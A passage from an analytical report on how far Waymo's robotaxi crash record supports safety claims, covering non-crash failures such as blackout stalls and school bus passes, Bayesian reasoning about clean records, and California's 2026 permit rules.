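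Testing a record repeatedly as it grows makes false alarms more likely. When there is no real difference, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. Testing at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the rate to about 14%, and ten points raise it to about 19%. Waymo updates its hub every quarter, but the schedule follows the federal data, so the company is not picking favorable moments. Its results for injuries and airbag deployments are also far too strong for repeated testing to explain.

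The updates can still give a false impression of progress. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes through December 2025 and a 95% reduction six months later, but both figures imply the same total of three crashes. The percentage rose because the cars drove another 100 million miles without a confirmed new case. If the driving had not improved and Waymo's earlier crash rate had continued, there was still a 17% chance of no new case over that distance.

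A company can similarly choose which outcomes to display. According to its release notes, Waymo (2025) refocused the hub in June 2025 on serious injuries, airbag deployments and injuries of any severity. It had good reason to do so because comparisons of minor crashes are unreliable, and it still offers figures for those crashes as downloads.

Repeatedly testing the data on deaths could be seriously misleading, because the result is close enough to the threshold that one good quarter could push it across. Waymo says it will evaluate fatal crashes once an advance power analysis indicates that it has enough miles to detect a difference. It should publish the required mileage and its benchmark now, then report the result when it reaches that mileage, whatever the result is.

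## Failures that do not appear in crash rates

Crash rates omit failures that don't involve a collision, such as blocking an ambulance or illegally passing a school bus. A few hundred million more miles may settle whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths, but crash rates will still omit these failures. Waymo has the strongest published crash record of any robotaxi company, yet cities and federal agencies have documented a series of such failures by its cars.

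### Stopping in the way

A driverless car that cannot work out how to continue will usually stop. This protects its passengers but can hold up traffic if the car stops in a lane. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote to the CPUC in January 2023, urging it to turn down Waymo's plan for a citywide commercial service. Its letter, which the California State Assembly quotes, described 911 calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic or driven erratically. The stops lasted from a few minutes to hours. The authority suspected that it had heard of only a fraction of them, since most reports came late at night, when few people were out, and many witnesses would not think of calling 911.

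In August 2023, days after the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise run its paid service around the clock, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. A crash rate would count only the collision.

San Francisco's firefighters now have a routine for dealing with a robotaxi in their way, which takes someone away from the emergency. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's emergency services, they first try to direct the car with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker system. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may let a firefighter drive it away.

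### The December 2025 blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

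The company's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven described Waymos blocking city transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

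Three of the stalled cars got in the fire department's way. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews. Another Waymo stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline for first responders was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that evening and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

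SFMTA concedes that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout, and most of the day's extra 911 calls had nothing to do with autonomous vehicles. It also thinks its staff undercounted incidents because they had more urgent work. In January, Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three is a small number, but a 40-minute delay to one ambulance could be fatal, and SFMTA does not say whether this one harmed the patient.

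Blackouts are also foreseeable. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center said the outage was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. San Francisco has to plan for a major earthquake too, when stalled cars could block evacuation routes.

### What remote staff do

Waymo's remote assistants advise the cars by answering questions the cars send. These included whether the car could safely cross during the blackout and, in a school bus case in Austin, "is this a school bus with active signals?"

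Outsiders do not know how often the cars need this help, so they cannot work out how many rider-only miles depended on a person's answer. At a March 2026 hearing on the blackout held by San Francisco's supervisors, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA.

Waymo's description of the blackout shows how easily readers can miss this help. Waymo reported that more than 96% of the stops ended when the car continued driving by itself. But the CPUC's definition of such a stop covers only cars that cannot proceed without outside assistance, so a person may have had to tell the software what to do before it drove on.

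Remote staff can also become a bottleneck. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per question, so together they can answer 2,400 an hour. If the fleet sends 2,000 questions an hour, the cars hardly wait, and the service could run smoothly for years. If demand then rises by half, to 3,000, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after two hours a car waits half an hour for an answer.

Because the crash rate reflects the cars and their remote staff together, it does not show how the software would perform alone, or what would happen if the fleet grew faster than the staff. Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would request confirmation less often. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some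 human checks that may have prevented crashes.

### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop and then drive on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a software release dated August 20, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive past it.

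Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and traced the first known case to September 22. Police and school officials issued 12 related citations between September 25 and November 14. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10, and reported no collisions.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta. The agency's opening summary lists no crashes or injuries. A regulator who looked only at crash data would have had no reason to investigate.

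These passes caused no known injuries, but that depended partly on where the children were and how other people reacted. According to Government Technology, the Austin school district described one Waymo that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road. Waymo says its sensors could still detect and avoid pedestrians during a pass. This probably makes such a pass safer than one by a driver looking at a phone, but there have been too few incidents to show how safe it is. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Even if none of these 25 passes injured anyone, the true chance of injury could be as high as 11% per pass.

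A much lower risk would still be alarming, but it would hardly change the crash rate. If one pass in 100 injured a child, 25 passes would cause a quarter of an injury on average, while Waymo's cars have been in about 180 injury crashes of all kinds.

The software update did not end the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes a later case in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them directly behind the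 Waymo, and nobody crashed.

This seems to have been a different failure from the one Waymo recalled, because the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The case makes it harder to judge the software by its driving record, because the software first did the right thing, the software and the person together then broke the law, and the trip added only crash-free rider-only miles to the crash statistics.

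In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymos. It said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the update. The period after the update was probably longer, so most incidents could fall within it even if the weekly rate dropped. For example, if 60% of the incidents came after the update, over three times as many weeks, the weekly rate would have halved. Outsiders cannot check, because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Even a halved rate would leave much of the problem unsolved, and NHTSA is right to ask why the passes continued.

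### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software failed to recognize the zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo lists no collisions among the 13 cases.

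The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, every Waymo that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The company restricted freeway driving after both the Phoenix and Bay Area incidents, began updating the software on June 16, and started returning to freeways on June 25. The update helps cars recognize construction zones and slows them down when they may be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote assistants to do more when a car enters one, whereas its remedy after the blackout was to rely on them less. The California DMV still imposed its freeway ban in November.

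### One fault in every car

If the 13 construction cases had happened independently over the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, the chance of seven on any given day would be less than one in ten million. The clustering is probably due partly to the roads, since several cars may have encountered the same closure. But the cars also ran the same software, so if one mishandled a layout of cones, others were likely to mishandle it too.

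The August release introduced the same fault across Waymo's fleet, roughly as if thousands of drivers in several cities had picked up the same bad habit in the same month. Human mistakes can cluster too, as they did when five drivers passed the Austin bus, but not on that scale.

A clean record is weaker evidence against a fault that a whole fleet shares than against mistakes that drivers make independently. Suppose 3,000 human drivers each have a one in 1,000 chance of making a certain mistake on any day. If their mistakes are independent, they will make three on an average day and more than ten on only about one day in 3,400. Now suppose 3,000 robotaxis share a fault that some rare condition triggers in all of them at once, on average one day in 1,000. The fleet also averages three failures a day, but because all 3,000 happen on the same day, it has a 69% chance of getting through a whole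 year without one.

Adding cars does little to solve this problem. Doubling the fleet doubles the miles driven each day, but many of the cars meet the same weather, power cuts and roadworks on the same day. By the rule of three, a year without a fleet-wide failure shows only that such failures happen no more than about three times a year, whether the fleet drove one million miles or 200 million.

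A newer driving system can share a fault with an older one. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* covers both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, which could slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it.

### How much these failures should count

Waymo's defenders can reply that crashes and injuries are the harms that matter most. The harms in the cases above are far smaller than the benefit of avoiding 841 injury crashes, as Waymo estimates it has, even if the true benefit is only half as large. Banning the cars because they sometimes block buses would probably lead to more injuries.

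Waymo can also fix every car quickly. After the flooding incident, it tightened the weather limits and updated the maps for all affected vehicles by the end of the same day, according to NHTSA, although the permanent remedy took longer. It updated the whole fleet within eight weeks of the first known school bus case, and no city can retrain all its drivers that fast. Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of illegal school bus passes that the Austin school district has reported this school year, according to School Bus Fleet.

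A fix that arrives quickly may still not work, however, and the system that sends fixes to every car also sent out the school bus fault. The thousands of violations by human drivers are also weak evidence of whether a person or an autonomous vehicle is more likely to pass a bus illegally, because people do far more of the driving in Austin.

In Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox*, Koopman accepts that nobody knows the cars to be "actively dangerous", but objects that companies want "a social license to break rules in dangerous ways" because they may save lives later. That criticism seems unfair in the case of school buses, because Waymo treated its cars' behavior around them as a defect and issued a recall. It fits better in San Francisco, where the cars regularly stop in bike lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. The head of the city's bicycle coalition says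 Waymo told advocates that respecting bike lanes was "too high a bar". Software cannot fix a violation that the company has chosen to allow, and a low crash rate does not give a company the right to choose which traffic laws it follows.

Waymo could answer some of these doubts by publishing, next to its crash figures, how often its cars and human drivers pass stopped school buses, measured per stopped bus encountered. It already has data on both. Its engineers found the school bus fault while analyzing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses, and its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass them before it decided on the recall.

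## Whether a record carries over to new software, cities and roads

Waymo blamed its school bus violations on a software release that it deployed widely in September 2025. The miles its cars had driven before then were good evidence about the older software, but they could not show whether the new release would wait for a stopped school bus.

Any driving record a company uses to seek permission likewise comes from particular software and vehicles on particular roads. But if a regulator lets the company add a city or a freeway, the permission covers later software, sometimes in a new vehicle, on roads where the company may have driven very little.

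Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical use, so any change rules out the old evidence. They suggest that this is "too Draconian", because small changes rarely ruin a reliable system and the old evidence still has some value. The amount depends on what changed.

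### New software and new vehicles

Waymo's crash rates pool all its driverless miles across software releases and vehicles. Waymo argues that dividing the miles would leave too little data in each group, and notes that researchers who study automatic emergency braking also combine systems from several manufacturers. Pooling makes sense for measuring how many crashes the cars have prevented so far, but it is less helpful for judging the next release, because the average can be good even if one version is bad.

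Waymo's rate of airbag crashes has roughly halved since its first 71.1 million miles, so its software updates probably haven't made the cars more dangerous on balance.

Crash data would quickly reveal some bad software releases but would hardly help detect others. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. A release that doubled the rate would bring the number to about 21, which would probably be noticeable. A release that doubled only the rate of serious-injury crashes would raise the expected number in four weeks from about 0.2 to 0.4, a difference too small to detect.

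A record may also not carry over to a new vehicle model, because its sensors sit in different places and its brakes and steering respond differently. The vehicle can also fail in ways unrelated to driving decisions. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that crashed after a wheel fell off, and three cases in which a passenger getting out opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. A model with different wheels and doors could have more or fewer such crashes. Waymo's hub divides its results by city and type of crash, not by vehicle, so its tables cannot show whether crash rates differ between models. Waymo's flooding recall showed that faults can carry over along with skills.

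### New cities

The evidence is much better for new cities, because Waymo has published results for Austin and Atlanta, which it entered after the other three areas. The table gives airbag crashes per million miles through June 2026.

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.30 | 1.32 |
| San Francisco | 0.32 | 1.93 |
| Los Angeles | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Austin | 0.24 | 2.32 |
| Atlanta | 0.23 | 2.77 |

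At the combined rate from Waymo's three older areas, its cars would have had about nine airbag crashes and 20 injury crashes over the 29.7 million miles they have driven in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's rates for these two cities imply that there were seven and 18. This is about as close as anyone could expect with such small numbers, and it is the best public evidence that Waymo's record carries over to new places.

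The percentage reduction in airbag crashes was a worse predictor. In the older areas, Waymo had about 80% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and the same reduction in Austin and Atlanta would have meant about 15 crashes. Waymo's crash rate seems to vary less from city to city than the human rate does, although seven crashes are too few to be sure. If the pattern holds, Waymo's advantage will be smaller in cities where people drive safely. For example, if Waymo had 0.3 airbag crashes per million miles in a city where human drivers had 0.6, the reduction would be only 50%.

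Waymo also chose which cities to enter and when, and presumably started where it expected to do well. Austin and Atlanta are both warm American cities, so success there is weaker evidence of how it would do in London or Minneapolis.

### Freeways and snow

Waymo's hub does not cover freeways. Some abilities should carry over from city streets, such as detecting other vehicles and predicting when they will change lanes. But a car braking at 8 meters per second squared needs about 53 meters to stop from 65 miles per hour, compared with 15 meters from 35. Stopping in the lane when the software cannot handle a situation is also much more dangerous on a freeway. The 13 construction-zone cases involved closed ramps and lanes, which the software had little chance to encounter in millions of miles on surface streets.

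A company will also need more miles to prove an improvement on freeways than on city streets, even if its fleet is much safer, because people crash less often per mile on freeways.

Waymo's comparison includes almost no snow, which hides lane markings, can cover sensors and lengthens stopping distances. A low crash rate in Phoenix may show that Waymo is a careful developer, but it doesn't measure how its cars drive on ice. A winter permit would therefore have to depend on other evidence, such as winter tests with a safety driver.

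### Building confidence from a clean record

Statisticians have tried to work out how much confidence a clean record can justify. In Bayesian inference, a person assigns a probability to each possible crash rate, then updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. The starting probabilities, called the prior, are the weak point because few people can defend a complete set of them for a crash rate they have never observed.

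In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% sure that the rate is below some target. They then use the least favorable result from all the priors that fit those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the RAND question. If the assessor starts out 90% sure that the cars are about 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million, are enough for 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

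Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, used the approach to study gradual expansion, in which a company starts small and grows as its record grows. Instead of estimating a crash rate, they asked how likely a system is to get through a limited amount of future operation without a mishap. Their basic model has four assumptions:

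- Every trip carries the same chance of a mishap, and one mishap does not make another more likely.
- Neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes.
- No mishap has happened so far.
- Before operation begins, someone can justify a probability, P, that the system is free of faults that would ever cause a mishap.

Suppose a fleet has driven some distance without a mishap and the company wants to drive *k* times as far again. If the fleet does have a fault, let *x* be the chance that it would have got through the past distance anyway. The chance of no mishap in the future distance is then

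R = [P + (1 − P) · xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) · x]

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses the value that makes R smallest.

With P = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the worst value of *x* is about 0.69. A much more serious fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a much milder one would do less harm later. After the clean record, the probability that the system has no fault rises from 90% to about 93%. In the other 7% of cases, the fleet has only a 16% chance of driving five times the past distance without a mishap. The overall chance of doing so is therefore 94%.

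A growing fleet drives that distance sooner. With a constant number of cars, one clean year would justify confidence in the next five. If the company adds cars at a steady rate from the start, that year would justify the same confidence for only about a year and a half. A company can therefore limit its risk by slowing its growth until its record covers more miles.

The answer still depends mostly on P. A company must start with P at 82% to be 95% confident about driving as far again as it already has, and at about 95% to be equally confident about driving 100 times as far. In the second case, the record has added almost nothing. The mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* likewise warns that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence people could justify before it.

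Bishop and colleagues think their assumptions suit something like a self-driving truck in an open-pit mine. They doubt that anyone could justify a high probability of zero faults for a car on public roads, and suggest using a very low mishap rate instead of zero, at least for short periods.

Waymo's case shows how demanding the conditions are. Its cars have already been in crashes, so the basic model could apply only to something rarer, such as fatal crashes that the cars cause. The cars do not seem to have caused any of the deaths so far. Someone who had been 90% sure that Waymo's cars would never cause a fatal crash could now be 94% confident that they won't cause one in the next 1.36 billion miles. But Waymo would have to keep the same software, cities and roads for that whole distance, which would take more than six years at 4 million miles a week.

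### If an update may have made the car worse

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an update made the software less safe, however good the old version was, and nobody knows by how much. In the worst case, a harmful update makes a mishap certain, so the 94% chance of avoiding one falls to 0.95 × 0.94, or about 89%. A longer record from before the update could raise the 94% toward 100%, but the result could never exceed 95%.

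Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, proved a similar limit for failure rates. Let φ be the probability that the change did no harm, *p* the highest acceptable rate, and ε a stricter rate that the developers were aiming for. Even if the old version had driven an unlimited distance without a failure, the confidence that the new version meets the limit is guaranteed to be only

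C = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where *n* is the number of failure-free miles since the change. When *n* is zero, C equals φ.

The table applies the formula to a limit of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, with a target 100 times stricter.

| Probability that the update did no harm | Confidence before any new miles | New miles for 95% confidence | New miles for 99% confidence |
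|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 157 million | 324 million |
| 90% | 90% | 76 million | 242 million |
| 95% | 95% | none | 167 million |
| 99% | 99% | none | none |

Waymo would need 19 weeks to drive 76 million miles at 4 million miles a week. In 2025 it updated its whole fleet within eight weeks of the first known school bus case, so a software release may be replaced before it has driven enough miles to justify confidence in it.

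A company with no previous record would need the same 76 million miles if it started out 90% sure that its system met the stricter target. The old record helps because people can often be more confident that an update did no harm than that a complicated new system is safe. If they can't, even an unlimited record would not reduce the miles needed.

This result depends on the condition "however good the old version was". Salako and colleagues studied a weaker belief, using the example of a company that tests a car in one city and wants to deploy it in another. The company thinks the second city is probably no more dangerous for the car, but it hasn't considered whether that depends on how well the car does in the first. At first, more clean miles in the first city reduce the number needed in the second, but beyond a certain point they increase it without limit.

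The company has not ruled out that the car does superbly in the first city and badly in the second. The better its record in the first city, the more seriously a cautious assessor has to take that possibility. Software that engineers have tuned for years in Phoenix might do superbly there because it fits Phoenix. A company expanding from a city with an excellent record therefore needs specific reasons to think the performance will carry over, such as tests on the new city's unusual intersections.

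Even a favorable change of conditions greatly reduces the value of old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer, with the same software in the same city. If the assessor is 90% sure that the new season is no worse, 1,000 driving situations without a failure in the old season count for only about 120 in the new one. If Waymo moved from Phoenix to a snowy city, an assessor could not reasonably assume that the new conditions were no worse, so this method would not count Waymo's Arizona miles.

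An assessor also needs a basis for choosing φ. Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have made similar systems less reliable, since bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. That takes detailed records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs which count errors without separating false alarms from missed hazards can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For robotaxis, outsiders lack even the software version, because companies can keep it confidential in their crash reports.

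### How Waymo judges a release before it drives

Waymo has to approve a release before it has driven any miles without a human, so the company can only predict how well the cars will do. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (2023), Waymo's study of its early driverless miles, describes crash results as a later check on those predictions. Waymo tests each candidate release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behavior and the operation of the service. In its safety case, Waymo explains why passing those tests means the risk is acceptable.

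A safety case links a broad claim to evidence through a series of narrower claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for autonomous systems for a British defense laboratory, recommend listing "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. For example, a company might claim that its car yields to pedestrians and offer 10,000 simulated crossings as evidence. One defeater would be that no simulated pedestrian stops or turns back halfway across. The company would have to answer it, perhaps with video from real streets, or weaken the claim.

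Simulation has long supplied part of Waymo's evidence. According to an older VentureBeat account, engineers simulated what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over, then added the scene to a library for testing future software. Such a library is good for catching old problems that come back, but it is less likely to catch new ones because someone must first have encountered or imagined the situation.

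Waymo also cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, but a sober driver who kept to the speed limit would have avoided many of them without any special skill. The software avoided 82% when it replaced the other driver, which is a better test of how it handles somebody else's mistake.

Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive driver, which it calls NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). The comparison shows how well a software release responds in the moments before a possible collision, but it would not show whether the car would wait for a school bus or stay out of a flooded road.

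Good results on all these tests can still leave serious doubt, because the safety case itself may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments failed badly. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system whose chance of a mishap, according to its safety case, is one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the safety case is wrong and the true figure is one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 1,000, almost all of it due to that 10% chance.

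Operating experience can reduce that doubt. A system with a one-in-100 chance of a mishap on each mission would complete 1,000 missions without one only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean run of that length would practically rule out a risk that high. It would do little to rule out a one-in-10,000 chance, because a system with that risk would still have a 90% chance of the same clean run.

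### Does a good record validate the process?

Waymo uses its crash record in much the same way. The company argues that good results on the road build confidence in its process for approving releases, and therefore in how safely its cars will drive in new places. This argument depends on Waymo continuing to judge equally well when a release is ready, even if the releases themselves differ.

This is a better argument than assuming that old crash rates will continue. If the process had been approving dangerous software, some of that software should have caused more crashes by now. Austin and Atlanta were also a fair test of the process, because their results could have been much worse than those in the older areas.

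In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that every software update, equipment change or new area can make past data less useful for predicting safety. A fleet that has been safer than human drivers may lose that advantage if an update introduces a major problem. Koopman's earlier post, *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, calls it unrealistic to assume that updates never create new defects.

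The school bus fault supports Koopman's argument. The release that caused it passed Waymo's process, and the crash record showed no sign of a problem. Good crash results are therefore evidence that the process prevents the crashes Waymo counts, but not that it catches other dangerous behavior.

The argument also has a much smaller sample than Waymo's mileage suggests. It tests the approval process, so 100 million miles with one release count as only one approval. If Waymo had approved 40 releases and none had done harm, the rule of three would still allow up to about 7% of its releases to be harmful. If one of the 40 had done harm, the limit would be about 11%, and φ in the formula could be as low as 89%. The sample for new cities is even smaller, with published results for only two cities added later.

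Waymo can limit the damage from a bad release by trying it on a few cars first, but a small trial will miss uncommon faults. The school bus fault led to 12 citations in about seven weeks. If only 5% of the cars had been running the faulty release, the expected number of citations in that time would have been 0.6, and Waymo might well have seen nothing unusual.

A company's old record keeps some value as evidence after a routine software update. Waymo has changed its software many times without any visible rise in its crash rate, and a regulator would be unreasonable to treat its next routine release like an unknown company's first. Koopman's objection is much stronger for a large change, such as a redesigned driving system or the move onto freeways. Waymo used the same process to approve freeway driving, and had to restrict it within months because its cars kept entering construction zones.

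Waymo could make its argument easier to test by publishing its predictions. Before each major release or expansion, it could state the rates it expects for crashes and for failures such as illegal school bus passes, then report the actual rates a few months later. A series of accurate predictions would be direct evidence that the process works, and regulators could see from any large error where it fails.

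## How regulators have used the record to grant and withdraw permission

California regulators decide on permits using test mileage, incident reports and written safety arguments. They do not ask companies to publish predictions and check them later. Crash rates had little influence on the two decisions that drew the most attention. In August 2023, the state allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco, mainly because each had filed an acceptable plan for protecting passengers. Eleven weeks later, it suspended Cruise's permits after one crash and the company's incomplete account of it.

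### The permit steps before and after April 2026

A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies for deployment. California's new rules keep that order but require more at each stage. They also open the process to heavy vehicles, those rated at 10,001 pounds or more, which the state had excluded.

| Stage | Before April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trained drivers, $5 million of insurance, earlier tests under controlled conditions | The same, plus a description of the safety case |
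| Driverless testing | A communication link to the car and a plan for dealing with police, but no minimum mileage | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver (500,000 for heavy vehicles), plus a description of the safety case |
| Driverless deployment | A summary of test miles, methods and crashes, but no minimum mileage | Another 50,000 miles of driverless testing (500,000 for heavy vehicles), a year of incident reports and a description of the safety case |

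Under the old rules, the summary a company submitted for deployment could include miles from test tracks and private roads. It had to list crashes that injured someone or did more than $1,000 of damage, and explain what the company had done about each cause. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8*, the text of the new deployment rules, counts only miles on public roads. The year of incident reports it requires covers collisions, hard braking and immobilizations.

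The legal test for approval also changed. Applicants once had to satisfy the DMV that their cars were "safe to operate on public roads", but now have to show that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk". The new wording is more accurate, since no car is perfectly safe. But the rules put no number on "unreasonable", so two officials could reach opposite decisions from the same crash record without either misreading the rule.

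Much therefore depends on the safety case. The California DMV first proposed that companies submit the full safety case, then settled for a "comprehensive description" of it, explaining that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous" and that no single safety standard exists for automated driving. The description must cover 14 topics, including remote operations and cybersecurity. The DMV can also ask for more information and consult outside experts. It should probably do both often, because a reviewer who sees only a summary of the evidence will struggle to find flaws in it.

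A company with a deployment permit must apply to the California DMV again before it adds territory, a type of road or a vehicle model, extends its hours, drops a weather restriction, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It needs 25,000 test miles for the change, or 250,000 for heavy vehicles. A new software release alone does not require a new application. The DMV wanted the software version in testing applications, but only as a "marker in time", because versions change often. Reviewing every release would be impractical, but without that review the permit covers software that nobody at the DMV has assessed.

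The rules also cover the people who help the cars remotely. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires companies to describe how they decide how many remote assistants must be available. Waymo declined to answer a similar question in public after the San Francisco blackout. The DMV had originally proposed an individual permit for every remote assistant, which SFMTA supported. The final text requires permits only for remote drivers, who control the car directly, while assistants need training and a driver's license.

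None of this changes what the CPUC requires of robotaxi companies, as Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, points out.

### What 50,000 miles can show

The DMV based the 50,000-mile threshold on the testing of companies that had already applied for and received driverless permits. It did not derive its mileage thresholds from a safety target, and it says it will not rely on mileage alone. The rules also set no maximum number of crashes, so companies must report their crashes and the DMV decides how to interpret them.

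If a company has no crashes in 50,000 miles, its true crash rate could still be as high as 60 per million miles, by the rule of three. Human drivers are involved in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, counting each vehicle in a crash separately.

| Test miles without a crash | Highest plausible crash rate per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 120 | 36 times as high |
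| 50,000 | 60 | 18 times as high |
| 500,000 | 6 | 1.8 times as high |
| 909,000 | 3.3 | the same |

At the human average of 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, a driver would have an 85% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 19% chance. A crash-free record is even weaker evidence at the first stage, because a safety driver is there to prevent crashes. The 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles seems to be a much stronger test, but a truck that spends most of its time on freeways should be compared with human-driven trucks on freeways, which do not crash at the average rate used here.

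The threshold is better at exposing a system that isn't ready. At the rate Nuro reported for 2025, 50,000 miles would produce about 77 disengagements, compared with fewer than one at Zoox's rate. A company with dozens of system failures would struggle to justify removing the safety driver. A small company can also manage the distance, since ten cars driving 100 miles a day each would finish in 50 days.

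A threshold high enough to show that the cars were no worse than human drivers would keep those ten cars testing for two and a half years, even if they never crashed and their software never changed. It would favor companies with large fleets and require more unproven driving on public streets. The DMV's low threshold is therefore defensible, provided nobody presents it as proof of safety.

The location of the miles may matter more than their number. Companies must drive them throughout the area they want to serve, and for light vehicles the DMV does not accept miles from other states. A company with an excellent record in Phoenix must still test in San Francisco to operate there. Developers of heavy vehicles can drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles outside California, in similar conditions, if they give the state the same reports.

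### The 2023 approvals

In April 2023 Cruise published a safety comparison for its first million driverless miles. Cruise reported fewer than half as many collisions as human drivers in a similar setting, and 92% fewer collisions in which its own car was mainly to blame. Even if the benchmark was fair, a million miles could show little about serious harm, because average drivers would have only about 0.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance by Waymo's current benchmark.

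At the time, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only at night and only on some San Francisco streets. In December 2022 it asked the CPUC to let it charge throughout the city, at all hours and at up to 35 miles per hour.

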